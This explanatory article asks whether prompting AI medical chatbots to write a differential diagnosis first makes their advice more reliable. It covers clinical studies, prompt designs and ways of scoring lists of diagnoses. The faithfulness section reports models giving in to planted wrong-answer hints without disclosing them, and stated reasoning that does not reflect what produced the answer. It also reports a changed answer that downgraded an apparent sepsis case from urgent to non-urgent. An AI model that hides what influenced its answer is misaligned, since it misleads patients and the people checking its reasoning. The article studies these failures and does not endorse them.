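# Differential diagnosis as a reasoning step in AI medical chatbots, and whether it makes their advice more reliable

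## What is a differential diagnosis, and how is a chatbot made to write one first?

A differential diagnosis, or differential, is a list, usually ranked, of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, examination findings and test results. Each condition is called a candidate diagnosis. Doctors learn to write differentials because most symptoms have several possible causes. Some AI medical chatbots now write them too, because their developers hope that listing alternatives first will lead the chatbots to draw fewer unsupported conclusions.

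Many people already ask chatbots about their symptoms. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, a quarter said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT healthcare questions each day, though not all of these questions are about symptoms.

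### What the list is for

The example throughout is a case from a set of US medical licensing questions used in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024). An 80-year-old woman breaks her hip in a fall, and surgeons fit an artificial joint the next day. Shortly afterwards, she suddenly becomes breathless. Her skin is bluish, and she is drowsy and confused. She has a temperature of 38.6 °C, a pulse of 135 and a blood oxygen level of 81%, which is dangerously low. Her chest has petechiae, which are small spots of bleeding under the skin. The expected answer is fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow enters the bloodstream and blocks small vessels in the lungs and elsewhere.

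*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (National Academies, 2015) describes how clinicians begin with a fairly broad list of possible diagnoses and narrow it as information comes in. For each one, they work out what they would expect to find if the patient had it, then check for it. A blood clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism) would explain this patient's breathlessness and racing pulse but not her petechiae. Fat embolism would explain all three, so it moves up the list. Once only one or two candidates remain, the clinician checks whether the leading one explains all the findings.

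Doctors also have to consider how serious each possible disease is. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* points out that the most probable disease may have little effect on the patient's outcome, while missing a less likely but severe one may have grave consequences. A dangerous condition that a doctor must consider even when it is not the most likely is called a cannot-miss diagnosis. The National Academies list pulmonary embolism among the diagnoses to establish immediately, because the benefit of prompt treatment can greatly exceed the harm of treating someone who did not need it. The threshold for ordering a test is therefore low, and the woman's doctors have good reason to look for a clot even if they think fat embolism is more probable.

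The list also shows what to ask or test next. *Cognitive schemes and strategies in diagnostic and therapeutic decision making*, a primer for trainee doctors, treats it as a guide to history-taking, examination and investigation. The primer also describes failure to consider alternatives as a well-recognized cause of diagnostic error. A finding is worth looking for if it helps distinguish between the possible diagnoses. Checking the skin of the woman's chest does this far better than counting her pulse, which nearly everything on her list would speed up.

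Bayes' theorem makes this exact. In the form that suits diagnosis, it reads:

odds of the disease after a finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the finding occurs in people with the disease, divided by how often it occurs in people without it. One of Savage and colleagues' prompts works through the hip case this way. Fat embolism starts at a probability of 0.05%. Petechiae raise it to 5%, the confusion to 10% and the recent bone surgery to 60%. Converted to odds, those steps imply likelihood ratios of roughly 105, 2 and 13.5, so the petechiae raise the odds the most. The percentages illustrate a style of reasoning and should not be taken as medical data. Most clinicians never do this arithmetic, but a good differential follows the same logic.

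Clinicians gather information until they can choose well what to do next, which may be to treat on a provisional diagnosis before they are certain. The opposite mistake to waiting too long is premature closure, which means settling on a conclusion before the available information supports it. A doctor who heard "breathless after hip surgery", assumed a clot and never looked at the woman's chest would be making this mistake, as would a chatbot that did the equivalent.

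### Turning the list into an instruction

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and produces text in response to a prompt, the text a user or developer gives it. A chatbot is a language model with a chat window. It usually also has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the user does not see.

A chain-of-thought prompt has the model reason in writing before it answers, without specifying the steps. The generic sentence "Let's think step by step" improves results on many tests, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), though often by less than a prompt written for the particular task. A developer can also include a few solved examples for the model to follow (few-shot prompting). A differential-first prompt is more specific than a chain-of-thought prompt because it instructs the model to write a differential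 before it answers.

Savage and colleagues wrote prompts of both kinds and included the same two solved cases in each. One of these is the hip patient's case, and the table shows both versions of it.

| | Chain-of-thought prompt | Differential-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Deduce the correct response step by step | Build a differential step by step, then deduce the correct response |
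| Opening facts | Hip repair, petechiae, a new need for oxygen | Shortness of breath after surgery on a long bone |
| Candidates | Fat embolism | Pulmonary embolism, fat embolism, heart attack, blood loss, anaphylaxis, drug reaction |
| Use of the petechiae | One fact among three | The reason to favor fat embolism |
| Answer | Fat embolism | Fat embolism |

Both rationales are only a few sentences long and reach the same diagnosis. The differential-first version adds five alternatives and uses the petechiae to help decide between the candidates. It is also easier to check, because a doctor can see that pulmonary embolism was on the list and would notice if it were missing. Savage and colleagues wanted rationales that doctors could check as well as accurate answers. GPT-4 was about as accurate with either prompt, while the older GPT-3.5 was less accurate with the differential prompt.

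Still, a clinician would consider this differential thin. It gives no specific reason for dropping any of the five alternative diagnoses, although the case contains some. For instance, the woman's blood pressure is 155/95, which fits poorly with anaphylaxis or heavy bleeding, since both usually lower it. The rationale also doesn't include a suggested test for the clot, which the petechiae make less likely but do not exclude. A model that copies this pattern will list diagnoses and then pick one, because it has no example of ruling out the others one at a time.

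More recent prompts are more detailed. The one in *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models in Brazilian Portuguese, tells the model to list possible diseases, compare each with the patient's symptoms, signs and test results, explain why it keeps or excludes each, and eliminate the less likely ones until the most probable remains. But neither this prompt nor the one from Savage and colleagues tells the model to keep a dangerous but unlikely condition on the list. The model may do so anyway, because the medical writing it was trained on does.

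Developers can also build the step in through training. The model in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. During training, the prompt instructed it to draft a differential and suggest tests, check for missed possibilities, and then repeat both steps. The final list ranks at most ten candidates. The model may stop when the list very probably contains the true diagnosis and is extremely unlikely to contain unrelated ones. The second condition keeps lists focused, but it could also discourage the model from including diagnoses that a doctor would keep as a precaution.

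Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they reply, without being told to, so they may write a differential that nobody requested. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual training method: the model produces a long stretch of reasoning, condenses it into a short answer, and earns a reward if the answer is correct. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that 29 openly downloadable models, told to show no working, still answered at length about a third of the time. They also note that the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer allow reasoning to be switched off. Their tests covered mathematics, logic and general knowledge, not medicine, but the same problem affects tests of medical chatbots. If researchers add a differential-first prompt to a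 current model and see little change, the list may be useless, or the model may have been writing one already.

### Where the list sits

Suppose the woman became breathless after she had gone home, and her daughter typed what she saw into a chatbot. A differential could enter that conversation in three places.

The model could write the differential in reasoning that the daughter never sees. It would consider a clot, a fat embolism, a heart attack and other possible causes, then reply only that her mother needs an ambulance. The list may have shaped that advice, but the daughter can't inspect it.

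The differential could also be a running list that the system updates during an interview. "My mother can't breathe properly" fits dozens of conditions, so the list starts long. A question about recent operations would separate many of them. If she has had one, clots and fat embolism move up the list, and a question about spots on the skin becomes worth asking. AMIE, a research system from Google, works roughly like this. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) explains that before each reply, the system summarizes the findings so far, writes a current differential, notes what information is missing, and assesses its confidence and the urgency of the case. A later version, described in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), can request photographs or documents to fill a gap. In one simulated consultation, it asked for pictures and became more confident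 in scabies after receiving them. The patient's screen showed the conversation but not the list.

Finally, the chatbot can show the differential in its reply. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom chatbot. One version showed its five best candidate diagnoses at every turn, along with questions to improve the answer. Another asked its questions first and showed five candidates only at the end. Both had instructions to rank conditions by how well they explained the person's particular combination of symptoms, even if a condition was less common, so the top entry was not necessarily the most probable. Both also had a separate instruction to recommend immediate care if the symptoms or a listed diagnosis clearly warranted it.

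A system may use one of these places without the others, or combine several. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that updates its differential at each turn to choose questions but must not give the patient a diagnosis. A second program checks every message and removes individual medical advice. The differential goes to a supervising doctor, who can edit it and decides what the patient hears. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of another version with 100 patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Its underlying model reasoned before replying, and the system kept a working differential to steer the interview. At the end, patients read a tentative set of possible diagnoses to discuss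 with their doctor.

Doctors also differ in whether they share their differential with patients. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, an experiment with written patient cases, 53% of participating doctors told a patient with changed bowel habits about the alternatives they had considered, while 47% mentioned only the most likely diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. In a case of anemia, 83% named a possible benign cause but only 42% mentioned cancer, even though the tests were meant to check for it. Because making a differential and sharing it are separate decisions, we can learn little about one from a study of the other.

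### Four meanings of "more reliable"

The claim that a differential makes a chatbot's advice more reliable could mean at least four things, and a chatbot can improve on one without improving on the others.

The simplest is a correct final diagnosis, as when the chatbot answers "fat embolism" for the hip patient and she does have one. Exam-style studies mostly measure this because a case with a known answer is easy to mark.

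A chatbot could also draw fewer conclusions that the facts do not support. If the daughter had written only that her mother was breathless after a hip operation, a confident answer of "fat embolism" would have been correct but unjustified, because nothing in her message would have favored it over a clot. The reliable response would be to say which diagnoses are still possible, or to ask for more information.

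Urgency advice, or triage, covers whether to seek care and how soon. It can be right even when the diagnosis is wrong. A chatbot that mistook the fat embolism for a pulmonary embolism would still send the woman to hospital at once, which is what matters most to the daughter. A chatbot can also name the condition correctly but misjudge the urgency, for example by suggesting a call to the clinic in the morning.

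The last meaning is better decisions by the patient or whoever is typing, which depend on the person as well as the model. The daughter might read six possible diagnoses, fix on "drug reaction" because it sounds the least frightening, and wait to see whether it passes. Or she might see "pulmonary embolism" and call an ambulance she would otherwise have put off calling.

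## Why might writing alternatives first change a chatbot's answer?

Medical teachers were telling doctors to consider alternative diagnoses long before anyone put the same instruction in a prompt. They mostly hoped that writing a list of alternatives would prevent premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis too early. Experiments with doctors and medical students only partly support this, but the conditions under which it helps people suggest what to look for in a language model.

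### Premature closure in medical students

Researchers have usually inferred premature closure from its results, such as an incomplete list of a patient's problems. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe it more directly by timing how long people spent reading. They asked 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates to each diagnose 12 vignettes (written patient cases).

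Every vignette had one version without a distracting finding, one with it at the beginning, and one with it at the end. A distracting finding is a detail that strongly suggests a disease the patient does not have. In one case, a man with signs of liver cirrhosis had an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. A student who answered "recurrent prostate cancer" had been misled by the distracting finding. Each student saw four cases in each version and no case twice.

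| | No distracting finding | Finding at the beginning | Finding at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Share of diagnoses that followed the distraction | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Reading time per word, in seconds | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

An early distracting finding cut accuracy by more than half. The students also read about 11% faster, as if they had made up their minds and were skimming the rest. When the finding came at the end, accuracy still fell, but reading time did not change significantly. Accuracy did not differ significantly between early and late placement, so the evidence for premature closure is mainly the faster reading. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the students may instead have kept looking, but only for facts that confirmed their first idea. The students had also been told to work as quickly as possible and that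 first impressions are often correct, which may have exaggerated the effect.

Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, interprets the same results differently. He argues that students treat the distracting finding as one more piece of clinical information. A program that applied Bayes' theorem would also raise the probability of recurrent cancer on learning of the operation, and that would be correct reasoning rather than a bias. This account does not explain why students read faster when the finding came early, but it does explain most of the drop in accuracy.

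Norman also doubts the usual remedy of teaching doctors to recognize their own biases. Five decades of research on such biases have produced little evidence that this teaching reduces diagnostic errors. A review, *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, similarly describes the effect of training in reasoning processes as null or minimal, and describes teaching doctors which features distinguish similar-looking diseases as more promising. Al Essa and colleagues agree that people are open to bias because they lack this kind of knowledge.

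If errors come from stopping too soon, a differential-first prompt should prevent some of them by telling the chatbot to keep going. The prompt may help less if errors come from not knowing which findings separate one disease from another, because a person can list all the right alternatives and still choose the wrong one.

### When reflection and checklists help

Structured reflection is the closest human equivalent of a detailed differential-first prompt. A doctor writes down a first diagnosis, notes the findings for and against it, lists alternatives, examines each the same way, and only then decides.

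Reflecting on a diagnosis seems to help most with hard cases. *Effects of reflective practice on the accuracy of medical diagnoses* (Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte, 2008) tested 42 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) in Brazil on 16 cases, some simple and some complex. Reflection improved diagnosis of the complex cases but made no difference to the simple ones.

Reflection also seems to require knowledge. Mamede, Splinter and colleagues (2012), in *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features*, compared quick diagnosis with reflection among 34 residents and 50 students in Rotterdam. Reflection raised the residents' share of correct diagnoses from 43% to 52%. Most of the gain came from resisting distracting findings, which led to 21% of their diagnoses when they worked quickly and 12% when they reflected. The students, who had not yet started their clinical placements,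 did not improve. Mamede and colleagues suggest that they did not know enough to tell which findings mattered.

An earlier Rotterdam experiment, *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), tested a different source of error, a new case's resemblance to one seen recently. Thirty-six residents reviewed six cases and then diagnosed eight new ones, four of which resembled the earlier cases but had different causes. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalikes and 2.19 on the others. When they went back and reflected on the lookalikes, their score rose to 2.03, though some of the improvement may have come from simply seeing those cases a second time.

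The clearest negative result comes from *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018). The study randomly assigned 186 students to give only a first impression, or to reflect after being asked for either two or six alternatives. Those who gave only a first impression were right 47% of the time. Students asked for two alternatives wrote down the right diagnosis in 70% of cases, and those asked for six did so in 72%, but their final answers were right only 42% and 41% of the time, neither significantly different from 47%. Students who reflected abandoned their first diagnosis in 70 cases, changing from a wrong answer to the right one in 30 and from the right answer to a wrong one in 40.

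Checklists work differently because they can supply diagnoses that the doctor has not thought of. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) separated this effect from that of listing one's own alternatives. Ninety students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness, choosing from 30 tests as they went. One group gave only a final diagnosis and was right 49% of the time. A second group wrote down and ranked every diagnosis it considered and was right 53% of the time, not a significant improvement. The remaining students did the same with a printed list of 17 possible causes beside them. They were right 75% of the time when the list included the right diagnosis and 43% of the time when it did not, which is not significantly below the first group's rate.

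The checklist also made students more confident, even when it omitted the right diagnosis. On a scale from 10 to 100, their average confidence was 59 without a checklist, 73 with one that included the right diagnosis, and 68 with one that didn't. The students knew the list might be incomplete, but seeing 17 plausible diagnoses still seems to have reassured them.

*Effects of the use of differential diagnosis checklist and general de-biasing checklist* (Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda, 2013) found that a checklist of possible diagnoses helped 188 students with difficult cases but made them less accurate on simple ones, where their first thought had been better. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of postgraduate trainees, found no significant difference with differential checklists.

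AHRQ, a US government health research agency, divides checklists into those that supply content, such as a list of diseases, and those that prompt a way of thinking, with questions such as "what else can it be?" It considers content checklists more promising, though it describes the evidence as thin. Most studies of checklists that prompt a way of thinking found no significant effect on accuracy.

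Such tools have a small benefit on average. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled 29 studies with 2,732 participants. It found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations after excluding three studies that first trained people to use the tool. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, found a larger effect for guided reflection, 0.38.

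A bare instruction to "write a differential first" resembles the weaker interventions here, since it prompts a way of thinking but supplies no diagnoses. A prompt that also demands evidence for and against each candidate is closer to structured reflection, and this difference may matter. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, separate two errors that can look the same from outside. In anchoring, a person gives too much weight to the first information received, and naming alternatives may be enough to correct it. In confirmation bias, a person searches selectively for support, and the remedy is to look deliberately for evidence against the favored diagnosis. Listing alternatives would do little on its own to correct confirmation bias.

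### How a written list enters the calculation

Whether any of this transfers to a chatbot depends on how a language model produces text. It writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, given the system prompt, the user's message and whatever it has already written. It selects one piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Once a model has written "pulmonary embolism, fat embolism, heart attack", those words become part of the input for everything that follows.

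A sum expresses the effect on the answer:

p(answer | case) = sum over lists of p(list | case) × p(answer | case, list)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula multiplies the probability that the model writes a particular list by the probability that it then gives the answer in question, and adds up the results for all possible lists. The sum is the overall probability of the answer. The model writes only one list in each conversation, so the same case can lead to different answers in different conversations.

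The formula describes a model that has been told to write a list. A model that answers directly has its own probability of being right, and the two need not match. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time when it answers directly, and that its lists contain the right diagnosis 80% of the time. For simplicity, suppose too that it never gives a final answer that is missing from its list. Its accuracy then depends on how often it chooses the right diagnosis when that diagnosis is there:

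- If it chooses correctly 45% of the time, accuracy is 0.80 × 0.45 = 36%, and the list has helped.
- If it chooses correctly 35% of the time, accuracy is 0.80 × 0.35 = 28%, and the list has done harm.

The break-even point is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. The lists are equally good in both cases, so a study that reports only how often a model's lists contain the right diagnosis cannot show whether writing them improved its answers.

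A longer list does not necessarily help. Extra candidates make it more likely that the list includes the right diagnosis, but they also give the model more wrong ones to choose from. If a longer list contained the right diagnosis 90% of the time and the model chose it in 38% of those cases, accuracy would be about 34%, lower than the 36% from the shorter list.

The student experiments fit the same arithmetic. In the table below, the first two rows come from Lambe and colleagues and the other three from Kämmer and colleagues. The "chosen when listed" column is final accuracy divided by the share of lists containing the right diagnosis, assuming, as in the example, that everyone's final answer was on their own list.

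| Students' task | Right diagnosis on own list | Chosen when listed | Needed to break even | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflect, two alternatives | 70% | 60% | 67% | 42% |
| Reflect, six alternatives | 72% | 57% | 65% | 41% |
| Write and rank own list | 69% | 77% | 71% | 53% |
| Same, with checklist containing the diagnosis | 89% | 84% | 55% | 75% |
| Same, with checklist omitting it | 66% | 65% | 74% | 43% |

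The students in Lambe and colleagues' study had good lists of possible diagnoses but lost the benefit when they chose from them. Only the group with a complete checklist improved substantially, because its students had better lists and also chose from them more successfully.

A model that writes its own differential has no such checklist. Its list draws only on the case and what the model learned in training. The list can still help, just as doing long multiplication on paper helps a person get more sums right without adding information. In the case of the 80-year-old woman who became breathless after hip surgery, writing "fat embolism" next to "pulmonary embolism" could make the model more likely to compare the two next, using the spots on her chest. A longer reply also gives the model more steps of calculation before it gives its answer.

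The same mechanism can also make the answer worse. If the model writes "pulmonary embolism" first and then adds a sentence about how common clots are after surgery, that sentence also becomes input and may make a clot the more likely final answer. Leaving fat embolism off the list is even worse, because the model will then probably compare only wrong diagnoses.

The list may also have no effect. The model may already favor an answer when it finishes reading the case, and then write a list to fit. In the formula, p(answer | case, list) would then be the same for every list, so the sum would equal that value whatever the model wrote. A reader could not detect this from the reply, because the list would still contain the answer, probably near the top, and the reasoning would still lead up to it.

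### Testing whether the reasoning drives the answer

Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. To test this, they change something and see what happens.

A researcher could test whether the list affects the answer by changing the list. Suppose a model lists pulmonary embolism, fat embolism, heart attack and blood loss for the hip patient, and then answers "fat embolism". The researcher could delete fat embolism from the list, or replace it with pneumonia, and have the model continue from the altered text. Reordering the list would show whether the model favors the diagnosis listed first. The researcher could also stop the model after its first candidate and have it answer immediately. If the answer is "fat embolism" every time, the list probably did little to produce it.

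Researchers can also add a hint to the question, such as "a nurse thinks this is a heart attack", without editing the model's reasoning. If the answer switches to heart attack but the reasoning never mentions the nurse, the explanation has left out something that influenced the answer.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran the largest medical test covered here, with 14 models, four sets of medical exam questions and about 364,000 responses. In one part, they altered the model's reasoning by cutting it in half, deleting a step, replacing a decisive word, inserting filler or swapping neighboring steps. They then had the model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models the change was at most 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

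In another part of the study, Xu and colleagues changed the question instead of the reasoning. They changed "reports fever" to "does not report fever", swapped "mild" and "severe", or altered the patient's age or sex. In 73% of these cases, the new reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. One question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", a Llama model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

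Two clinicians checked 197 of the altered questions and almost always considered the original answer still defensible, so an unchanged answer is not in itself a mistake. The problem is that the models' reasoning seldom mentioned the new fact. A model might have used the fact without mentioning it, and this test would miss that. The tests on altered reasoning do not have this weakness, and neither does a third comparison, in which nine of the models were about as accurate without a chain-of-thought prompt as with one. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored more than 10 points higher without it.

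The clinicians also looked at 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful. In one, the answer went from urgent to non-urgent after a change to the demographic details of a patient who appeared to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Most of the models were small ones that anyone can download, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Two had extra training in reasoning. One of these, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, ignored changes to the question in 51% of cases, a lower rate than most of the others. Xu and colleagues also tested three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that altering the reasoning barely affected their accuracy. They kept only these models' answers, so there is no record of whether the models' reasoning reflected the changed facts.

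*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models, using 100 US licensing-exam questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each step of a model's reasoning, the researchers blanked out the matching part of the question and asked it again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because exam cases often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A model could use all of them and still answer correctly when one is missing. A good doctor would still suspect a fat embolism if the hip patient's confusion were left out. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. But ChatGPT had initially answered only eight of the 100 questions wrongly, so the correction rate is based on very few cases.

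The results of their hint test are harder to dismiss. They added a line saying that a particular wrong option was correct. Claude chose that option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%, although all three had answered at least 86% of the questions correctly without hints. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. A patient who writes "I think it's just a pulled muscle" gives a chatbot a similar hint, and these results suggest that the chatbot's explanation might not show how much the remark influenced its answer.

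Afolabi and colleagues also describe a 2025 benchmark, MedOmni-45°, which tests medical reasoning under seven kinds of hint. It scores models on accuracy, resistance to misleading hints, and disclosure of the hints' influence, and no model did well on all three. Work outside medicine had already reached similar conclusions about stated reasoning, though researchers disagree about what hint tests measure. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and another arguing that measured faithfulness depends on the method used.

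When a test alters a model's reasoning, the model may defer to the altered text simply because it is there, even if its own reasoning would not have influenced the answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a paper on medical models that interpret images, points out that earlier tests did not control for this deference. Deference can't explain Xu and colleagues' main result, that answers hardly changed, because it would have made them change more. But if a tester deleted a diagnosis from a differential and the answer switched, deference could be the cause, so the switch alone would not show that the original list had influenced the answer.

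Neither Xu and colleagues nor Afolabi and colleagues asked their models for a differential. They tested ordinary step-by-step reasoning on multiple-choice questions, and that format could matter a good deal because the answer options already provide a short list of candidates. A model that drops "fat embolism" while reasoning can still find it among the options. The hip patient's daughter gives the chatbot no options, so a diagnosis the model leaves off its list may never come up again. A differential could therefore influence the chatbot's answer more than reasoning influences an exam answer, for better or worse. Xu and colleagues suggest extending their method to cases with free-text answers, which would be a fairer test of it.

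Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" when it does not drive the answer, and they note that it could still help a person check the result. If a diagnosis is missing from the chatbot's list, the reader has a reason to look again, even if the list had no effect on the answer. But a list that includes pulmonary embolism does not prove that the model weighed it before answering.

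## How is a list of candidate diagnoses scored?

Scoring a differential means deciding what to compare it with, when two names count as the same disease, what to calculate, and who does the marking. These choices can change the result a great deal, and they probably explain much of the gap between two studies published in 2026. One found that about four in five of the diagnoses chatbots suggested were plausible, while the other reported failure rates on differentials that were often above 80%.

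### What to compare the list with

A reference standard is the diagnosis, or set of diagnoses, that researchers compare a list with. The simplest is the patient's final diagnosis. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks* (Shujaat, Riaz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of mouth and jaw disease. Some studies took the final diagnosis from a biopsy, some from a published case report and some from a panel of specialists. The reviewers did not pool the results, partly because of these differences.

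Scoring a list against the final diagnosis checks only one entry. The hip patient had a fat embolism, but pulmonary embolism was a cannot-miss diagnosis. A list that left out pulmonary embolism would be more dangerous than one that included it, but would score just as well.

To judge the other entries, researchers need a reference differential. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), one specialist read the full report of each case and listed five to ten diagnoses, so the reference reflects one person's opinion. The SymptomAI researchers reduced this problem by using a panel of clinicians, but panels can also be wrong. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues had pairs of senior specialists agree on diagnoses for 300 patients at a Johannesburg hospital. Even more senior specialists then re-examined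 20 cases in which the pairs and the AI models disagreed most, and overall their verdicts favored the models.

A textbook answer key is the same for every model and is easy to reuse, but it exists only for textbook cases. Lists for real illnesses can be scored from patients' own reports. In *Medical Expert Knowledge Meets AI to Enhance Symptom Checker Performance*, a study of Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, people used a symptom checker and then reported whether their illness was among its suggestions. This method works only if the patient already has a correct diagnosis and recognizes it on the list.

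The reference can also come from other AI models. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) gave each case to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and kept the diagnoses that at least two of the three suggested. This lets researchers score thousands of patient questions with no recorded final diagnosis. However, if all three models overlook a disease, a chatbot that also overlooks it loses no marks.

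### When two names mean the same disease

"Heart attack" and "acute myocardial infarction" are clearly the same diagnosis, but other pairs are harder to judge. Li and colleagues told their automated grader to accept synonyms and abbreviations, a disease and its subtypes, a cause and the condition that clearly results from it, and a disease process and its typical manifestation. They told it to reject different causes of the same symptom, conditions that only tend to occur together, and any doubtful match. Under the subtype rule, a chatbot that wrote only "embolism" could get credit for both fat embolism and pulmonary embolism, even though the two need different treatment.

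Matching errors can make scores too low or too high. Two clinicians who reviewed a sample of Li and colleagues' pairs usually agreed with the matches, but they considered many of the rejected pairs close or vague matches, so those scores are probably a little low. In *ROUNDS* (2026), a test of how models revise their diagnoses, GPT-5-mini rarely missed a valid match, but two resident physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it accepted, so some of the scores may be too high.

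Specialists have the same difficulty. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, two specialists marked 600 answers as right or wrong and disagreed about 26, mostly because of synonyms or closely related terms. Some researchers instead compare codes from the International Classification of Diseases. This makes the matching repeatable, but all diseases within a category can then count as the same.

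### Measures that look for one diagnosis

A common measure is top-k accuracy, where k is a number the researcher chooses:

top-k accuracy = cases with the reference diagnosis among the first k candidates ÷ all cases

Top-1 accuracy counts only the first candidate, while top-10 accuracy counts a match anywhere in the first ten. Counting more candidates can raise the score but never lower it, because a diagnosis among the first three is also among the first ten. If researchers give credit for a match anywhere on the list, a chatbot that writes ten candidates has an advantage over one that writes three, and its wrong candidates don't lower its score.

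Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, measured how large this advantage can be. They took 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and showed GPT-5 only the beginning of each one. With about 40 words or fewer, out of roughly 1,080 in a typical case, GPT-5 scored as follows:

| Measure | Share of cases with the correct diagnosis |
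|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 12% |
| Top-3 accuracy | 14% |
| Top-10 accuracy | 42% |

Given only the opening words of one case, "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this", GPT-5 ranked the correct diagnosis, a rare inflammation of the brain, first. It could only have used her age and sex, and perhaps some knowledge of what the journal tends to publish. Buckley and colleagues suggest that scoring methods like this one may reward good guesses without testing whether a model can revise a first impression or avoid premature closure.

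Top-k accuracy also gives no credit for a diagnosis that is close to the correct one. Bond and colleagues published a scale that gives partial credit in 2012, to evaluate the diagnostic software of the time. Researchers now use this scale, which has no score of 1, to evaluate language models.

| Score | Best candidate on the list |
|---|---|
| 5 | The correct diagnosis |
| 4 | Very close, but not exact |
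| 3 | Closely related, and might have helped |
| 2 | Related, but unlikely to help |
| 0 | Nothing close |

Markers can disagree about scores in the middle of the scale. In one published case, a woman had a pregnancy-related heart attack, and GPT-4 suggested peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart muscle around the time of birth. This was wrong, but a marker could reasonably give it a 3 because it identifies a heart problem. Bond's scale also depends only on the best candidate, so it rewards long lists, like top-k accuracy.

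Researchers knew about this problem long before chatbots. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a 2016 review of older diagnostic programs, treats a list's relevance and comprehensiveness as separate qualities. In one comparison of four programs, experts considered only 21% to 46% of the suggested diagnoses appropriate. For *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (2020), three doctors rated whole lists from "poor" to "excellent". A list could be rated "poor" either for omitting the most important condition or for including diseases unrelated to the symptoms. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) uses a similar scale from 0 to 3. A list that includes the final diagnosis can still get only 2 if its coverage or ranking is inadequate.

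### Measures that look at the whole list

Li and colleagues replaced the overall rating with four calculations. Their reference lists plausible diagnoses and marks which ones are highly likely and which are cannot-miss. A diagnosis can be both.

- plausibility = candidates that match a plausible diagnosis ÷ all candidates on the list
- coverage of likely diagnoses = highly likely diagnoses that the list includes ÷ all highly likely diagnoses in the reference
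- coverage of cannot-miss diagnoses = cannot-miss diagnoses that the list includes ÷ all cannot-miss diagnoses in the reference
- breadth = number of candidates on the list

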